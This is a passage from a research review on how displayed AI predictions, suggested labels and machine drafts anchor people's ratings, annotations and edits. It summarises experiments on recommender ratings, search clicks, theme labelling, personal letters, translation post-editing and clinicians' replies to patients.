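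| 55 | 55 (unchanged) | 55 (unchanged) | 53 | 53 |
| 10 | 50 | 40 | 26 | 26 |

With enough different proposals, a developer could tell the three costs apart. A fixed cost produces either full corrections or none, a cost per point makes corrections cluster at 40 and 60, and a squared cost leaves a constant share of the gap uncorrected. But the last two columns are identical for every possible proposal, because a squared cost with a multiplier of k produces the same corrections as anchoring with γ = k ÷ (1 + k). A cost per point also produces the same corrections as stopping at the first acceptable score, if the person accepts anything from 40 to 60. So however many corrections the developer collects, their size cannot establish whether effort or anchoring kept people close to the proposal.

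### Changing the cost or the stakes

To separate the two explanations, a developer has to change something besides the proposal, such as raising the stakes. If formality matters twice as much to the person with the squared cost, perhaps because the email is going to an important client, they will correct 90 to about 67 instead of 74. An anchored person whose γ does not depend on the stakes will still correct it to 74.

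If people change an answer more when the stakes are higher, that shows effort was involved, but it may be the effort of thinking rather than of editing. Participants predicting bus departures in a study by Lieder and colleagues also moved further from their starting point when errors carried larger penalties, and they had nothing to retype. If higher stakes make no difference, that is only weak evidence of anchoring, because the stakes may have been too low to matter. Incentives have usually had little effect on numerical anchoring.

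Making edits easier tests the effect of editing effort more directly. Halving the squared penalty for editing has the same effect as doubling the stakes, so the correction again moves to 67. The developer might add a button that makes a draft less formal, and compare people who have it with people who have to retype. The experiment in *Bias in the Loop* instead made each correction take more work, and people made fewer of them.

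The developer can also remove the work of editing by offering two finished versions, one at 74 and one at 50, without saying which is closer to the original draft. Choosing either takes one click. Someone who stopped at 74 because of the effort will choose 50, while someone who has come to see 74 as the right level will choose 74. Effort can't explain a choice of 74. A choice of 50 is less conclusive, because seeing a good alternative may also free a person from the draft's influence. In practice, the developer doesn't know that the person prefers 50, but can offer a version a little further in the direction of the correction, such as 66.

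### Do people revise AI text more when they have a reason to?

*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) tests whether rewards change how people use AI text. In two preregistered experiments, 200 people wrote short stories and 400 wrote pitches of 100 to 125 words for a digital camera. Half of the participants in each experiment could use a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, and had to send it at least one request. The researchers also told half of the participants that bonuses would go to the most original entries, and the other half that bonuses would depend on technical quality, such as clear organisation.

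Most people who had the chatbot asked it for at least one complete draft (91% in the story experiment and 83% in the pitch experiment). To estimate how much of each final text came from the chatbot, Jo and Raghavan split the text into short overlapping sequences of words and measured the share that had appeared in the chatbot's replies but not in the participant's own request. In the pitch experiment, the median share was 0.87 among people rewarded for quality and 0.67 among people rewarded for originality. The originality group's pitches also differed more from one another on six of seven preregistered measures. In the story experiment, the originality group's stories also differed more from one another on most of these measures, but the differences could have been due to chance.

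The amount of AI text that people keep therefore varies, and a developer shouldn't treat the 0.87 as a measure of how much people liked the chatbot's writing. However, the comparison of 0.67 with 0.87 was exploratory. The measure also includes passages the chatbot rewrote at the participant's request, so it doesn't show how much of a first draft people left unchanged.

It is harder to tell whether the originality group overcame effort or anchoring, because the reward changed their goal as well as their motivation to edit. Someone who wants to stand out has reason to avoid a chatbot's phrasing even if they like it. In the formality example, suppose a reward moves the person's target from 50 to 30 while γ stays at 0.6. They will correct the draft from 90 to 66 instead of 74, although anchoring and the effort of editing are unchanged. A cleaner experiment would keep the goal the same and vary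 only the size of the bonus or the time needed to make a change.

The results suggest that putting more work into requests did little to add variety. In the pitch experiment, the originality group put barely more effort into their requests than the quality group. In the story experiment, they spent up to 50% longer writing requests, with no clear gain in variety. Jo and Raghavan infer that most of the added variety came from people's own writing and editing. Even so, half of the originality group submitted pitches in which at least two thirds of the sequences came from the chatbot. They may have kept that much because they liked it, because it had shaped their idea of a good pitch, or because they had nine minutes to write and no time to replace it.

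### When the instructions ask for small changes

The two groups also received different instructions. In the story experiment, the originality group was told to find their own voice and stand out, while the quality group was told to aim for an A in an introductory writing class. Either instruction could affect how much a person rewrites, even without a bonus.

Professional editors may be explicitly told to make only small corrections. Translation agencies often tell post-editors to reuse as much of the machine's text as possible, fixing errors of meaning but leaving clumsy sentences that a reader can understand. A post-editor who follows these rules will keep many sentences they dislike. The unchanged sentences show what the agency accepts, and a model trained to copy them will learn the agency's minimum standard as if it were good style.

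Such a rule can also lead an editor to stop at 74. Suppose an employer requires every email to score below 75 for formality and tells staff to change no more than necessary. An employee who prefers 50 and receives a draft at 90 will lower it to 74, even if editing is effortless and the draft doesn't influence their judgement. Developers who collect professional edits should therefore store the instructions with the edits and avoid pooling edits made under different rules.

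## How far does a displayed answer pull ratings, rankings and labels?

Ratings make it easiest to separate the pull of a displayed answer from the effort of editing. A viewer rating a programme has to enter a score whatever the system predicted, and two stars take as many clicks as four. Researchers can also randomly raise or lower the displayed prediction. If people who saw higher predictions then give higher ratings, the display must be the cause.

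### Films, television programmes and jokes

*Is seeing believing?* (Cosley, Lam and colleagues, 2003) describes an early experiment with a recommender system, a program that predicts how much each user will like things such as films. People re-rated films they had already rated. When the screen showed no prediction, they gave much the same rating as before. They tended to rate a film higher when the screen showed a "prediction" one star above their earlier rating, and lower when it showed one star below. The earlier ratings served as a comparison that the displayed predictions had not influenced. But people were rating the films from memory, and may have used the predictions to fill gaps in it.

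In *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2011) asked people to rate something they had just seen, which removed most of the need for memory. In their first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known comedy and rated it from 1 to 5, with half stars allowed. Before they rated it, the researchers told most of them that a recommender system had predicted they would give it 1.5 or 4.5, though the researchers had chosen both numbers themselves. Some people saw the number before the episode and others after it. A further group read that the system was in early development and that its prediction was tentative.

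| Prediction | Average rating after 1.5 | Average rating after 4.5 | Weight on the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, shown before the episode | 2.78 | 3.48 | 0.23 |
| Confident, shown after the episode | 2.88 | 3.43 | 0.18 |
| Tentative, shown before the episode | 2.83 | 3.08 | 0.08 |

The anchoring weight is the difference between the two average ratings divided by the three stars between the predictions. People who saw no prediction gave the episode 3.22 stars on average. The low prediction of 1.5 lowered ratings by 0.44 and the high prediction of 4.5 raised them by 0.26, but only the low prediction's effect was statistically clear. The low prediction was also further from 3.22. As shares of each prediction's distance from 3.22, the shifts are 0.26 for the low prediction and 0.20 for the high one, so a single anchoring weight describes both fairly well.

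Whether people saw the predicted rating before or after the episode made no detectable difference to its effect on their ratings. If a low prediction had made them enjoy the episode less, it should have lowered their ratings more when they saw it first. Adomavicius and colleagues infer that the prediction influences people while they are deciding on a rating, not while they are watching. The result fits a change in judgement better than a change in enjoyment, although a prediction shown afterwards could still alter how someone remembers the episode.

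*Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, the 2013 journal version of the study, concludes that the pull also depends on how reliable the system seems, and takes this as evidence that the effect is not purely numerical. The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The gap between the high and low groups was 0.70 stars with the confident wording and 0.25 with the tentative wording. With about 30 people in each group, the difference between the two gaps could easily be due to chance.

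In the second experiment, a working recommender system predicted ratings for 197 people, each of whom watched a programme they had not seen before. The researchers raised the displayed prediction by 1.5 stars for one group, lowered it by 1.5 for a second, left it unchanged for a third and showed a fourth no prediction. Ratings averaged 0.40 stars above the system's original prediction in the first group and 0.12 below it in the second. A 3-star difference in the displayed prediction therefore shifted ratings by 0.52 stars, a weight of 0.17.

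### A steady slope

The third experiment tested whether larger changes to a prediction have larger effects. Each of 61 people rated 50 jokes, then rated 40 more that were each shown with a predicted rating. The researchers left ten of these predictions unchanged and raised or lowered the others by 0.5, 1 or 1.5 stars. Slides from a talk by the same team, *Understanding the Implications of Recommender Systems on Our Views and Behaviors*, give the average result for each change.

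| Change to the displayed prediction | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | None | +0.5 | +1 | +1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating minus the original prediction | −0.53 | −0.41 | −0.23 | −0.20 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.53 |

Ratings moved by an average of 0.35 stars for every star added to or subtracted from the prediction, and Adomavicius and colleagues found no significant departure from a straight line. If people adjusted away from the prediction only until they reached a score they found acceptable, shifting the prediction further would eventually stop changing their ratings. The effect showed no sign of levelling off at 1.5 stars, so at least over this range, it is more accurate to say that people correct a constant share of the gap between the prediction and their own opinion. In coactive learning, that kind of pull slows a system down but doesn't make it stop at the wrong answer.

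The formula for γ also implies that ratings should bunch around an unaltered prediction, but the data fit this less well. If 35% of each person's disagreement with the system disappeared, the spread of ratings around the prediction should be 35% smaller than when people see no prediction. For the jokes, the standard deviation was only 9% smaller, at 0.97 with unaltered predictions and 1.07 without any. Some of the spread presumably comes from mood, rounding and inconsistency, which a prediction doesn't reduce. The comparison is also rough, because the jokes without predictions came last and not everyone saw them. But a developer who tried to undo the pull by scaling up every rating's distance from the prediction would get a standard deviation of about 1.49, greatly exaggerating how far people disagree with the system.

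People differed in how strongly the predictions swayed them. For each person, the study correlated the change to the prediction with the difference between their rating and the original prediction. These correlations averaged 0.37 but ranged from −0.27 to 0.87. If everyone were equally susceptible, chance would probably produce a narrower range. Röseler, Weber and colleagues found that most anchoring experiments cannot identify easily swayed people. This experiment was better suited to doing so because each person answered many questions of the same kind and saw predictions that were too high as well as too low. But it doesn't show that someone who is easily swayed about jokes would also be easily swayed by a drafted email.

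### Prices, averages and the form of the display

*Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) reviews a decade of research on "preference pollution", its term for any effect a recommendation has on the rating a person gives after trying the item. It reports that ratings of films, television programmes, songs and jokes usually shift by 0.35 stars for each one-star change in the recommended rating. The paper's own two television experiments found smaller effects, about half to two thirds of that size.

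Displayed ratings also affect how much people will pay. In experiments with digital songs, participants listened to a sample and named their own price, from 0 to 99 cents. Raising the predicted rating by one star raised the price they offered by almost 20%. Participants could buy the songs, so a lack of incentives can't explain the result. Another experiment compared a personal prediction with the average rating from other users. The two had about the same effect on people's ratings, and showing both together had no more effect than showing one.

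Whether the pull lasts is unknown. The review lists testing it after a day, a week or a month as a question for future research. A pull that disappeared by the next day would suggest that the number had distorted people's reports of what they liked, while a lasting one would be harder to distinguish from a changed preference.

A developer might hope to weaken the pull by displaying predictions differently. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019) compared seven displays of predicted joke ratings, some of them graphics, such as a partly filled bar. They raised some predictions by one star and lowered others by one, so the high and low displays were two stars apart. The paper's appendices report the resulting difference in people's ratings.

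| Display | Difference in ratings (stars) | Share of the two-star difference |
|---|---|---|
| Precise number | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Vague number | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| Stars only | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Stars with a number | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Precise graphic | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Vague graphic | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Only two possible values | 0.45 | 0.22 |

No display removed the effect, and vagueness made no clear difference, but graphics had less influence than numbers. This may be because people were answering on a numerical scale, which made a number easier to copy. A second experiment tested this by varying the form of the answer as well as the form of the prediction. The difference in ratings was 0.70 for graphics and 0.79 for numbers when the two forms matched, and 0.49 or 0.55 when they did not. With these altered predictions, numbers had no more influence than graphics once matching was taken into account.

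Corrections are especially exposed to the pull of a displayed answer, because a person who edits a score, a label or a sentence in place gives a final answer in the same form as the proposed one. A teacher who sees an essay's predicted mark as a shaded bar and types a number may be less influenced than one who is shown "90" and asked to change it. If the joke results apply here, showing the bar instead of the number would weaken the pull by around 30%.

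The pull also makes a recommender system look more accurate than it is. Suppose Tom would give a film 3 stars and the system predicts 4.5. If the prediction has a weight of 0.35, he gives the film about 3.5. The system's error then appears to be 1 star instead of 1.5, and the next version will train on a rating that is half a star too high. Cosley, Lam and colleagues had already worried that anyone who wants to promote a film could raise its predicted rating so that users' own ratings would follow.

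### How clicks can correct a ranking that also biases them

A ranking influences people differently, because its order affects which items they look at. In web search, most clicks go to the top few results. Someone who never reaches the eighth result can't show a preference for it, however good it is. So we might expect a ranking inferred from clicks to repeat the system's own order.

Shivaswamy and Joachims checked this using records from an experiment in which 16 undergraduates answered ten questions with Google. About a third of the students saw the results in their normal order, another third saw the top two swapped, and the rest saw the top ten reversed. To infer a better ranking, the researchers took the results from a student's first search on a question and moved everything the student had clicked to the top. Five other students independently ranked the results for relevance, and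 the researchers scored both lists against those rankings.

The inferred ranking was better than the displayed one for about 60% of the queries and worse for about 10%. The two scored equally for the remaining 30%, usually because the student had clicked only the top result or nothing at all, which left the ranking unchanged. Excluding the unchanged rankings, clicks improved the ranking about four times in five. Shivaswamy and Joachims use this result to support the central assumption of coactive learning, that a correction is usually better than what the system proposed.

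The two findings are compatible because people with a strong preference for the top of the list mostly fail to correct the ranking, rather than correct it wrongly. Suppose 100 people make the same search and the best result is in third place. Sixty click only the top result, 30 find the third and click it, and 10 click a poor result in second place. The top result gets twice as many clicks as the best one, so position has influenced people. But the 60 clicks on the top result leave the ranking unchanged, and 30 of the other 40 improve it.

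A click on a lower result is much stronger evidence of preference than a click on the top one, because the person had to pass over something easier to reach. A click on the top result might reflect its quality or its position, and the rule for building the inferred ranking can't separate the two. If a student clicked the first and fourth results, the rule would move the fourth up to second place and keep the first where it was, even if the student found the fourth far more useful.

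The experiment probably makes clicks look more useful than they are in some respects. About two thirds of the students saw results that the researchers had deliberately put out of order, and a bad ranking is easier to improve. The students also made 2.2 searches per question on average, and the inferred ranking included results they had clicked in later searches, so some of the improvement may have come from results that a student found by typing a better query rather than from reordering the original list. The significance test counted queries, although all of them came from the same 16 people. The result is still good evidence that clicks can point in the right direction when people are looking for factual answers. It is weaker evidence about matters of taste, because five assessors can't establish what another person should prefer.

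A high ranking may strongly influence what people choose to try without changing how much they later say they liked it. Adomavicius and colleagues report experiments in which some people saw a list described as the system's top recommendations, and others saw a list without that description. The description had no detectable effect on people's later ratings unless the list also showed predicted scores.

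None of these experiments asked people to put a displayed list into the order they wanted. That kind of correction would leave a more explicit record, but much of the recorded order would still come from the system. A list of ten items contains 45 pairs. If someone drags the last item to the top and stops, nine pairs change order and the other 36, or 80%, stay as the system arranged them, although the person may have thought about only one item.

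### Suggested labels with no right answer

Labels allow less gradual movement than ratings, since an annotator either applies a label or doesn't. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested AI suggestions on a task where reasonable people often disagree. The main materials were 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination, and annotators marked which of 20 themes, such as mistrust or a wish to get back to normal, appeared in each. The experiment had 410 annotators, including those in replications with a second AI model and with conversations from Boston.

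Some annotators saw no suggestions. Others saw a list of labels chosen by GPT-4, with or without a note that an AI had suggested them. The rest saw GPT-4's choices already highlighted on the answer screen. Five people labelled each excerpt in each condition. The table shows how many of GPT-4's labels the annotators also applied, depending on how many of the five had to agree for a label to count.

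| Agreement required | Annotators who saw no suggestions | Annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

At the usual threshold of three, the annotators who saw suggestions accepted more than two thirds of the labels that an unaided group would have left out. The effort of correction is unlikely to be the main reason. In the conditions with a written list, annotators had to select each label, so following the suggestions took no fewer clicks than applying other labels. Annotators who saw suggestions also did not rush. They spent 66 to 79 seconds on an excerpt on average, compared with 54 seconds without suggestions, though part of the extra time went on a question about how helpful the suggestions were. They were just as likely as the unaided group to pass checks of whether they had understood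 the task.

Majority voting probably makes the shift look larger than it was for each person. Suppose each of five annotators has a 40% chance of choosing a certain label without help and a 70% chance after seeing it suggested. If they decide separately, the chance that at least three choose it rises from 32% to 84%, so a 30-point shift in each individual becomes a 52-point shift in the majority. Voting normally cancels out individual errors, but here the same suggestion pulls every annotator in the same direction.

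The new labels also made the AI look better. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 by its F1, a number from 0 to 1 that reflects both how many of the correct labels a system finds and how many of its own labels are correct. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided annotators and 0.79 against annotators who had seen its suggestions, although its labels were exactly the same. The new labels would also give a health department a different idea of what had persuaded people. Majorities of unaided annotators found only four excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, while majorities of those who had seen a list of suggestions found 19.

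None of this shows that the suggestions made the labels worse. An annotator who has to keep 20 themes in mind may overlook one that clearly applies, and a suggestion can remind them of it. Annotators who saw suggestions reported that they understood the task better and felt more confident. But they may also have accepted doubtful readings that were plausible and already on the screen. Comparing their labels with the unaided ones measures how far the suggestions shifted them, but it can't measure error without an agreed standard.

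Labels from a second AI system would not supply that standard. Those from another model, Llama, agreed with GPT-4's more than either model's agreed with the unaided annotators'. Both models may apply the themes in a way that people would not on their own. When annotators received Llama's suggestions instead, their labels moved towards those too.

### Suggested labels with a right answer

The task in *Bias in the Loop* did have a right answer. Its 2,784 participants checked emissions figures, supposedly extracted by an AI, against tables from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and built mistakes into some of them. Experts had already established the correct values, so the researchers could measure undercorrection, the share of wrong figures that people accept, and overcorrection, the share of right figures that they reject.

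How often people caught a mistake depended on what they needed to know to spot it. They caught 82% of spelling mistakes such as mixed-up digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of mistakes that broke the task's rules about which figures count, even though those rules appeared at the bottom of every screen.

The other 69% cannot simply be attributed to anchoring, because every participant saw a suggestion and there are no independent answers to compare. People who misunderstood the rules might have chosen the same wrong figure from the table without a suggestion. Participants were also quite willing to overrule the AI when they thought they had found an error. The figure shown for BlackBerry was correct, but recognising this required specialist knowledge of how companies account for electricity, and only 21% of people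 accepted it.

Schroeder and colleagues' labelling experiment measured how far suggestions moved people's answers, but not whether people were right to move. The labelling experiment in *Bias in the Loop* measured how often people were wrong, but not how much of that error the suggestions caused. The pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* could measure both because it had correct answers and answers people gave without seeing a suggestion.

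Early experience of the AI made little difference. The first three figures were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half, yet both groups did equally well on the next seven tables. People may still follow a system less when they think it is unreliable, because participants who missed the early mistakes had no reason to become suspicious, and being told that a system is tentative is a clearer warning than seeing its mistakes. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants also had no clear effect.

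Attitudes to AI mattered more. About 1,200 of the participants had answered six questions about AI a week earlier. Those with more favourable views accepted more wrong figures. More sceptical participants corrected more figures, including some that were right, but were more accurate overall. The pattern remained after the analysis allowed for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. But the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so some other difference between the groups may explain the pattern.

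The sceptics' advantage also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Of the seven figures that counted towards accuracy, four were wrong and three were right, so a person who rejected every figure without reading it would have scored 57%, against 43% for someone who accepted them all. With this mix, a sceptic who catches 10 percentage points more of the wrong figures than an enthusiast, but also rejects 10 points more of the right ones, would be about 1 point more accurate overall. If only one figure in ten were wrong, the same sceptic would be 8 points less accurate. A developer who recruited sceptical reviewers because of this experiment could therefore get less accurate labels if the system were usually right.

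### Where the pull is strong and where it is weak

In the rating and theme-labelling experiments, people stayed closer to the displayed answer than expected from comparisons with an independent group or a randomly altered display, even though disagreeing took no extra clicks. They still disagreed with it substantially. For example, viewers who saw a prediction of 1.5 gave the comedy an average of 2.78. The displayed answer therefore explains part of the closeness in every case, but how much varies widely.

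| Task | What the display changed | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rating a television programme | Score | Weight of 0.17 to 0.23 with a confident prediction |
| Rating jokes | Score | Weight of 0.22 to 0.40, depending on the display |
| Searching the web | Which results people examine and click | No weight measured; about a quarter of queries left the ranking unchanged |
| Labelling themes in conversations | Which labels a majority applies | Suggested labels applied rose from 40% to 81–87% |
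| Checking emissions figures | Whether people accept the figure | 18% to 69% of mistakes accepted, with no unaided group |

These figures are on different scales, so they can't be ranked against each other. A weight of 0.35 means that a score moves about a third of the way towards the displayed answer. A label either changes or stays the same, and a small influence may be enough to change an undecided annotator's choice. This difference alone could explain part of the contrast between jokes and themes.

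Uncertainty probably also explains part of the difference. Someone who has just watched a comedy has a fairly good idea of whether it was funny. The annotators were applying an unfamiliar list of themes to strangers' conversations, and often disagreed with one another when they worked without help. The results of the emissions task fit this explanation, since people caught most of the mistakes they could check against the table and missed most that depended on the rules. But no experiment compared these tasks using the same people and the same kind of suggestion, so differences in participants, AI systems and instructions may also have contributed.

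A weight measured on one task is therefore a poor guide to the weight on another. Even within the joke experiments, the weight ranged from 0.22 to 0.40 when only the on-screen display of the prediction changed. A developer who used the average of 0.35 to adjust essay marks or theme labels could easily remove too much or too little of the system's influence.

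## Does an edited draft match what the person would have written?

Unlike a score, which can only move up or down, an edited text can differ from the draft in some ways and stay close to it in others. Someone might correct every fact in a letter and keep all of its phrasing. It is also difficult to compare the edited text with the person's unassisted writing, because the two may share few words.

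### Letters, vows and eulogies

Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, studied writing in which people want to sound like themselves. They recruited 100 people online and analysed the work of 81. Each participant chose six of eight tasks, such as an apology, a thank-you letter or wedding vows. On average, they rated the importance of their personal style at 4.7 out of 5.

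Participants listed details for each of the six tasks. For two tasks, picked at random, they then wrote the text themselves. For the other four, an OpenAI model turned the details into a draft of about 150 words, which they edited to reflect their own style. They had to spend at least two minutes on each draft but didn't have to change anything.

Baumler and colleagues measured style with a program trained to recognise authors, because texts as different as an apology and wedding vows share few words even when the same person writes both. The program turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts by the same author tend to get similar lists. To test it, they gave it one unassisted text and 81 candidates, one of them by the same person. It ranked the right candidate first 45% of the time, compared with about 1% for guessing.

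| Comparison | Difference (Hedges' g) |
|---|---|
| Similarity to the person's unassisted writing, after editing compared with before | 0.55 |
| Similarity to the model's writing, after editing compared with before | −0.41 |
| After editing, similarity to the person's unassisted writing compared with similarity to the model's | −1.43 |
| People's own ratings of how much a text sounds like them, edited compared with unassisted | 0.01 |

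Editing moved the texts towards each person's own style and away from the model's, but the edited texts were still much closer to the model's. A second style program gave the same pattern, with a larger gap (−2.30).

The scores give a rough idea of how far editing moved the drafts. On the tasks where style mattered most to people, editing raised the drafts' similarity to their own writing from 0.51 to 0.56 and lowered the similarity to the model's from 0.73 to 0.69, so the gap between the two scores shrank by about two fifths, from 0.22 to 0.13. A letter that someone writes alone should resemble their other writing more than it resembles the model's, so a full correction would do more than close the gap. If the letter's similarity to their own writing would be 0.1 higher than its similarity to the model's, then editing covered 0.09 of a distance of 0.32, which would make the anchoring weight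 γ about 0.7. The 0.1 is a guess, and similarity scores don't behave exactly like distances, so the true γ could be quite different.

Nobody both edited a draft and wrote unassisted for the same task, so the experiment compares, say, Tom's edited apology with his unassisted wedding speech. Baumler and colleagues acknowledge that this may underestimate how well the edited texts captured people's styles. The change of task probably doesn't explain the gap of −1.43, though, because they also compared the edited apology with the model's wedding speeches, so it should lower both similarities. A bigger problem is that the model's texts closely resemble one another, while a person's own writing varies, so a text can more easily score as close to the model's style than to its author's. The similarity between two texts that the same person wrote alone would be a fairer benchmark.

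Baumler and colleagues also excluded anyone who never edited a draft, so the results leave out the people who stayed closest to the drafts. Participants may have been less careful because they invented their details and didn't send the letters to anyone. But they believed a $3 bonus depended on keeping a consistent style, which gave them a reason to edit.

### What people change and what they miss

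People edited the drafts toward their own style. An edited letter resembled its editor's unassisted writing more than it resembled other participants' unassisted writing, so people did more than make the drafts sound generally human. But it resembled other participants' edited letters even more closely (g = 1.14). The text that people left alone had the same style for everyone. A system that learns from these letters can therefore learn something about the user from the changes, but the unchanged sentences mostly reflect the model.

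Participants seem to have fixed the features they noticed. Their edited texts contained five times as many contractions as the drafts, and they removed 23% of the 254 em dashes, which many readers now associate with AI. They were less likely to remove words such as "exploring", "guiding" and "understanding". Each of these words appeared at least 15 times in the drafts they edited and at most once in everything they wrote alone, but participants deleted each one only about twice.

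In one of the more successful edits, a participant gave an apology letter British spellings, admitted to causing a scene in the restaurant and added "to put it mildly!" The letter's score on an AI detector fell from almost 1 to almost 0, although most of the model's sentences remained. Another participant changed the opening of some wedding vows from "My love" to "My soon to be husband" and made a few other small changes, but the vows became no more like the participant's own writing.

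The style program also gives higher scores for habits that a writing assistant should perhaps not learn. One participant never put a space after a comma. When this person added two lines to a draft, its similarity to their own writing rose from 0.57 to 0.80. Correcting the missing spaces and a misspelling lowered it to 0.70, so those errors accounted for almost half of the increase.

Participants thought their edited and unassisted texts sounded equally like them. They may have overlooked differences that the program detected, or they may not consider those differences part of their style. Their ratings correlated only weakly (0.24) with the measured similarity, so neither is a good substitute for the other.

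### Suggestions beside an empty page

In the letter experiment, the draft was already in the box where people wrote, and every sentence stayed unless someone removed it. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, put the AI's suggestion beside an empty box. Their 47 participants read a short story by O. Henry and did two writing tasks about it, one with a suggestion and one without. The suggestion was a complete answer for the analytical task, and a list of key points with a proposed structure for the creative task.

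Any two answers about the same story will share some words, so Welzel and Vincent also compared the suggestion with the unassisted answers, whose writers had never seen it. The table shows the number of distinct words that an answer shared with the suggestion, divided by the number of distinct words in the two texts combined.

| Task | Without a suggestion | With a suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Analytical (complete answer shown) | 0.104 | 0.128 |
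| Creative (key points shown) | 0.082 | 0.087 |
| Both | 0.093 | 0.108 |

On the analytical task, seeing the AI's complete answer made people's wording somewhat more like the AI's, but on the creative task the difference could easily be due to chance. Even on the analytical task, about four fifths of the overlap with the AI's wording would have been there without the suggestion. A developer who looked only at the assisted answers would wrongly attribute all of the overlap to the AI's influence.

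These tests were exploratory and used several measures on a small group, so the exact figures are uncertain. Word overlap also misses borrowed ideas. About half of the participants saw a suggestion on each task, but more said they had used it on the creative task (22) than on the analytical one (15), even though the wording of the creative answers barely changed. Across both tasks, 28 of the 47 said they would have answered differently without the suggestion. It may have changed what they chose to write about, even if they used few of its words.

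### Two drafts for the same paper

Researchers can also detect a draft's influence by giving people different drafts of the same text. In *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026) analysed 869 sessions in which people with relevant experience edited abstracts. Each of 45 computer science papers had two abstracts, the published one and an AI-written one, and participants received one of the two at random.

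The AI-written abstracts began with clearer sentences and the human-written ones with better links between sentences, and these differences remained after an average of about 270 recorded edits per session. If everyone had edited towards their own idea of a good abstract, the two kinds should have ended up with similar styles. Editing clearly changed only the AI-written abstracts. It made them more concise, but it also weakened one of their strengths by making it less obvious who was doing what in each sentence.

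People were randomly assigned a version to edit, so this is good evidence that the starting text affects the final one, but it doesn't show that they preferred something other than what they wrote. They earned a reward if reviewers accepted their abstract after comparing it with the original, so they had a reason to change little. They were also summarising someone else's research and may have had no firm view of how the abstract should read.

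### What translators keep

Translators have corrected machine output for much longer than most writers have. Researchers call the style of the resulting translations "post-editese". Toral (2019), in *Post-editese*, looked for it in three collections of texts by measuring how varied their vocabulary was, dividing the number of different words in a text by its total number of words. Machine translations had the least varied vocabulary, translations from scratch the most, and post-edited translations came in between.

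The results allow a rough calculation of γ for this one feature, vocabulary variety. If translators working from scratch show how varied the vocabulary would have been without the machine, we can calculate what share of the machine's shortfall editors left in place.

| Texts | Languages | Machine's shortfall | Shortfall after editing | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | German to English | 2.9% | 2.1% | 70% |
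| News | English to German | 3.6% | 1.8% | 50% |
| News | Spanish to German | 5.9% | 1.3% | 21% |
| Subtitles | English to German | 10.9% | 3.9% | 35% |
| Subtitles | English to French | 6.0% | 1.2% | 19% |
| News | Chinese to English | 7.0% | 4.8% | 68% |

The shares vary widely, and each collection has a flaw that could distort them. In the first collection, which covers the first three rows, the from-scratch versions came from Czech originals, not from the texts the machines translated. For the subtitles, volunteers may have done the from-scratch translations, while professionals did the editing. In the Chinese collection, the editors corrected output from a different system than the one that supplied the machine's score. The editors in the first two collections also had instructions to edit lightly.

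The traces are not necessarily faults. Toral notes that post-edited translations often contain as few errors as those done from scratch, or fewer. In an experiment that Toral reviews, Daems and colleagues (2017) found that neither translation students nor a computer program could tell the post-edited news articles from those translated from scratch.

Translators also keep more of a text when it is better, so small corrections can partly reflect a good translation. In *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance*, Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues (2021) gave 15 professionals English documents with Czech translations, some by people and the rest by 13 machine systems. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between the original translation and the edited one was 0.90 for the human translations and 0.75 on average for the machines, ranging from 0.65 to 0.80. The editors didn't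 know where each translation came from, so prejudice against machines can't explain the difference.

A second group of professionals then reviewed the translations. Some were unedited, either human translations or the output of one of the better machine systems. The similarity was 0.92 for the unedited machine text and 0.87 for the human text. The first group had changed the same system's text much more, with a similarity of 0.80. The reviewers were told to fix only true errors, which probably explains why they changed so little of the machine's text.

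These results come from machine translation systems that are several years old, and current language models make different mistakes. More recent work suggests that edited texts still contain traces of the machine's draft, at least in literature. *Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation* (2026) cites a finding by Castilho and Resende (2022) that post-edited literary texts are closer in style to the machine's version than to human translations.

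However, people do not always leave good drafts alone. In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026), human editors changed 52% of the segments in other people's translations. They were slightly more likely to change very literal passages (correlation 0.03). Language models given the same job rewrote 87% to 99% of the segments. If models edit this heavily in other tasks, those that simulate users in tests of learning methods may depart much further from drafts than real people do.

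### Doctors who start again

Clinicians who answer patients' messages often keep little of an AI draft. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, followed 100 clinicians at a Dutch teaching hospital for 16 weeks. Each clinician saw the patient's message with a draft by GPT-4 and chose whether to start from the draft or from a blank reply. They started from the draft in 58% of the 919 replies they sent. Only 43% of those replies, or about a quarter of the total, kept at least 10% of the draft, as measured by BLEU-1, which counts matching words.

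| How the reply began | Replies | Overlap with the draft (ROUGE-1, median) | Total time (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 390 | 0.16 | 157 seconds |
| From the draft, keeping less than 10% | 302 | 0.58 | 171 seconds |
| From the draft, keeping 10% or more | 227 | 0.86 | 153 seconds |

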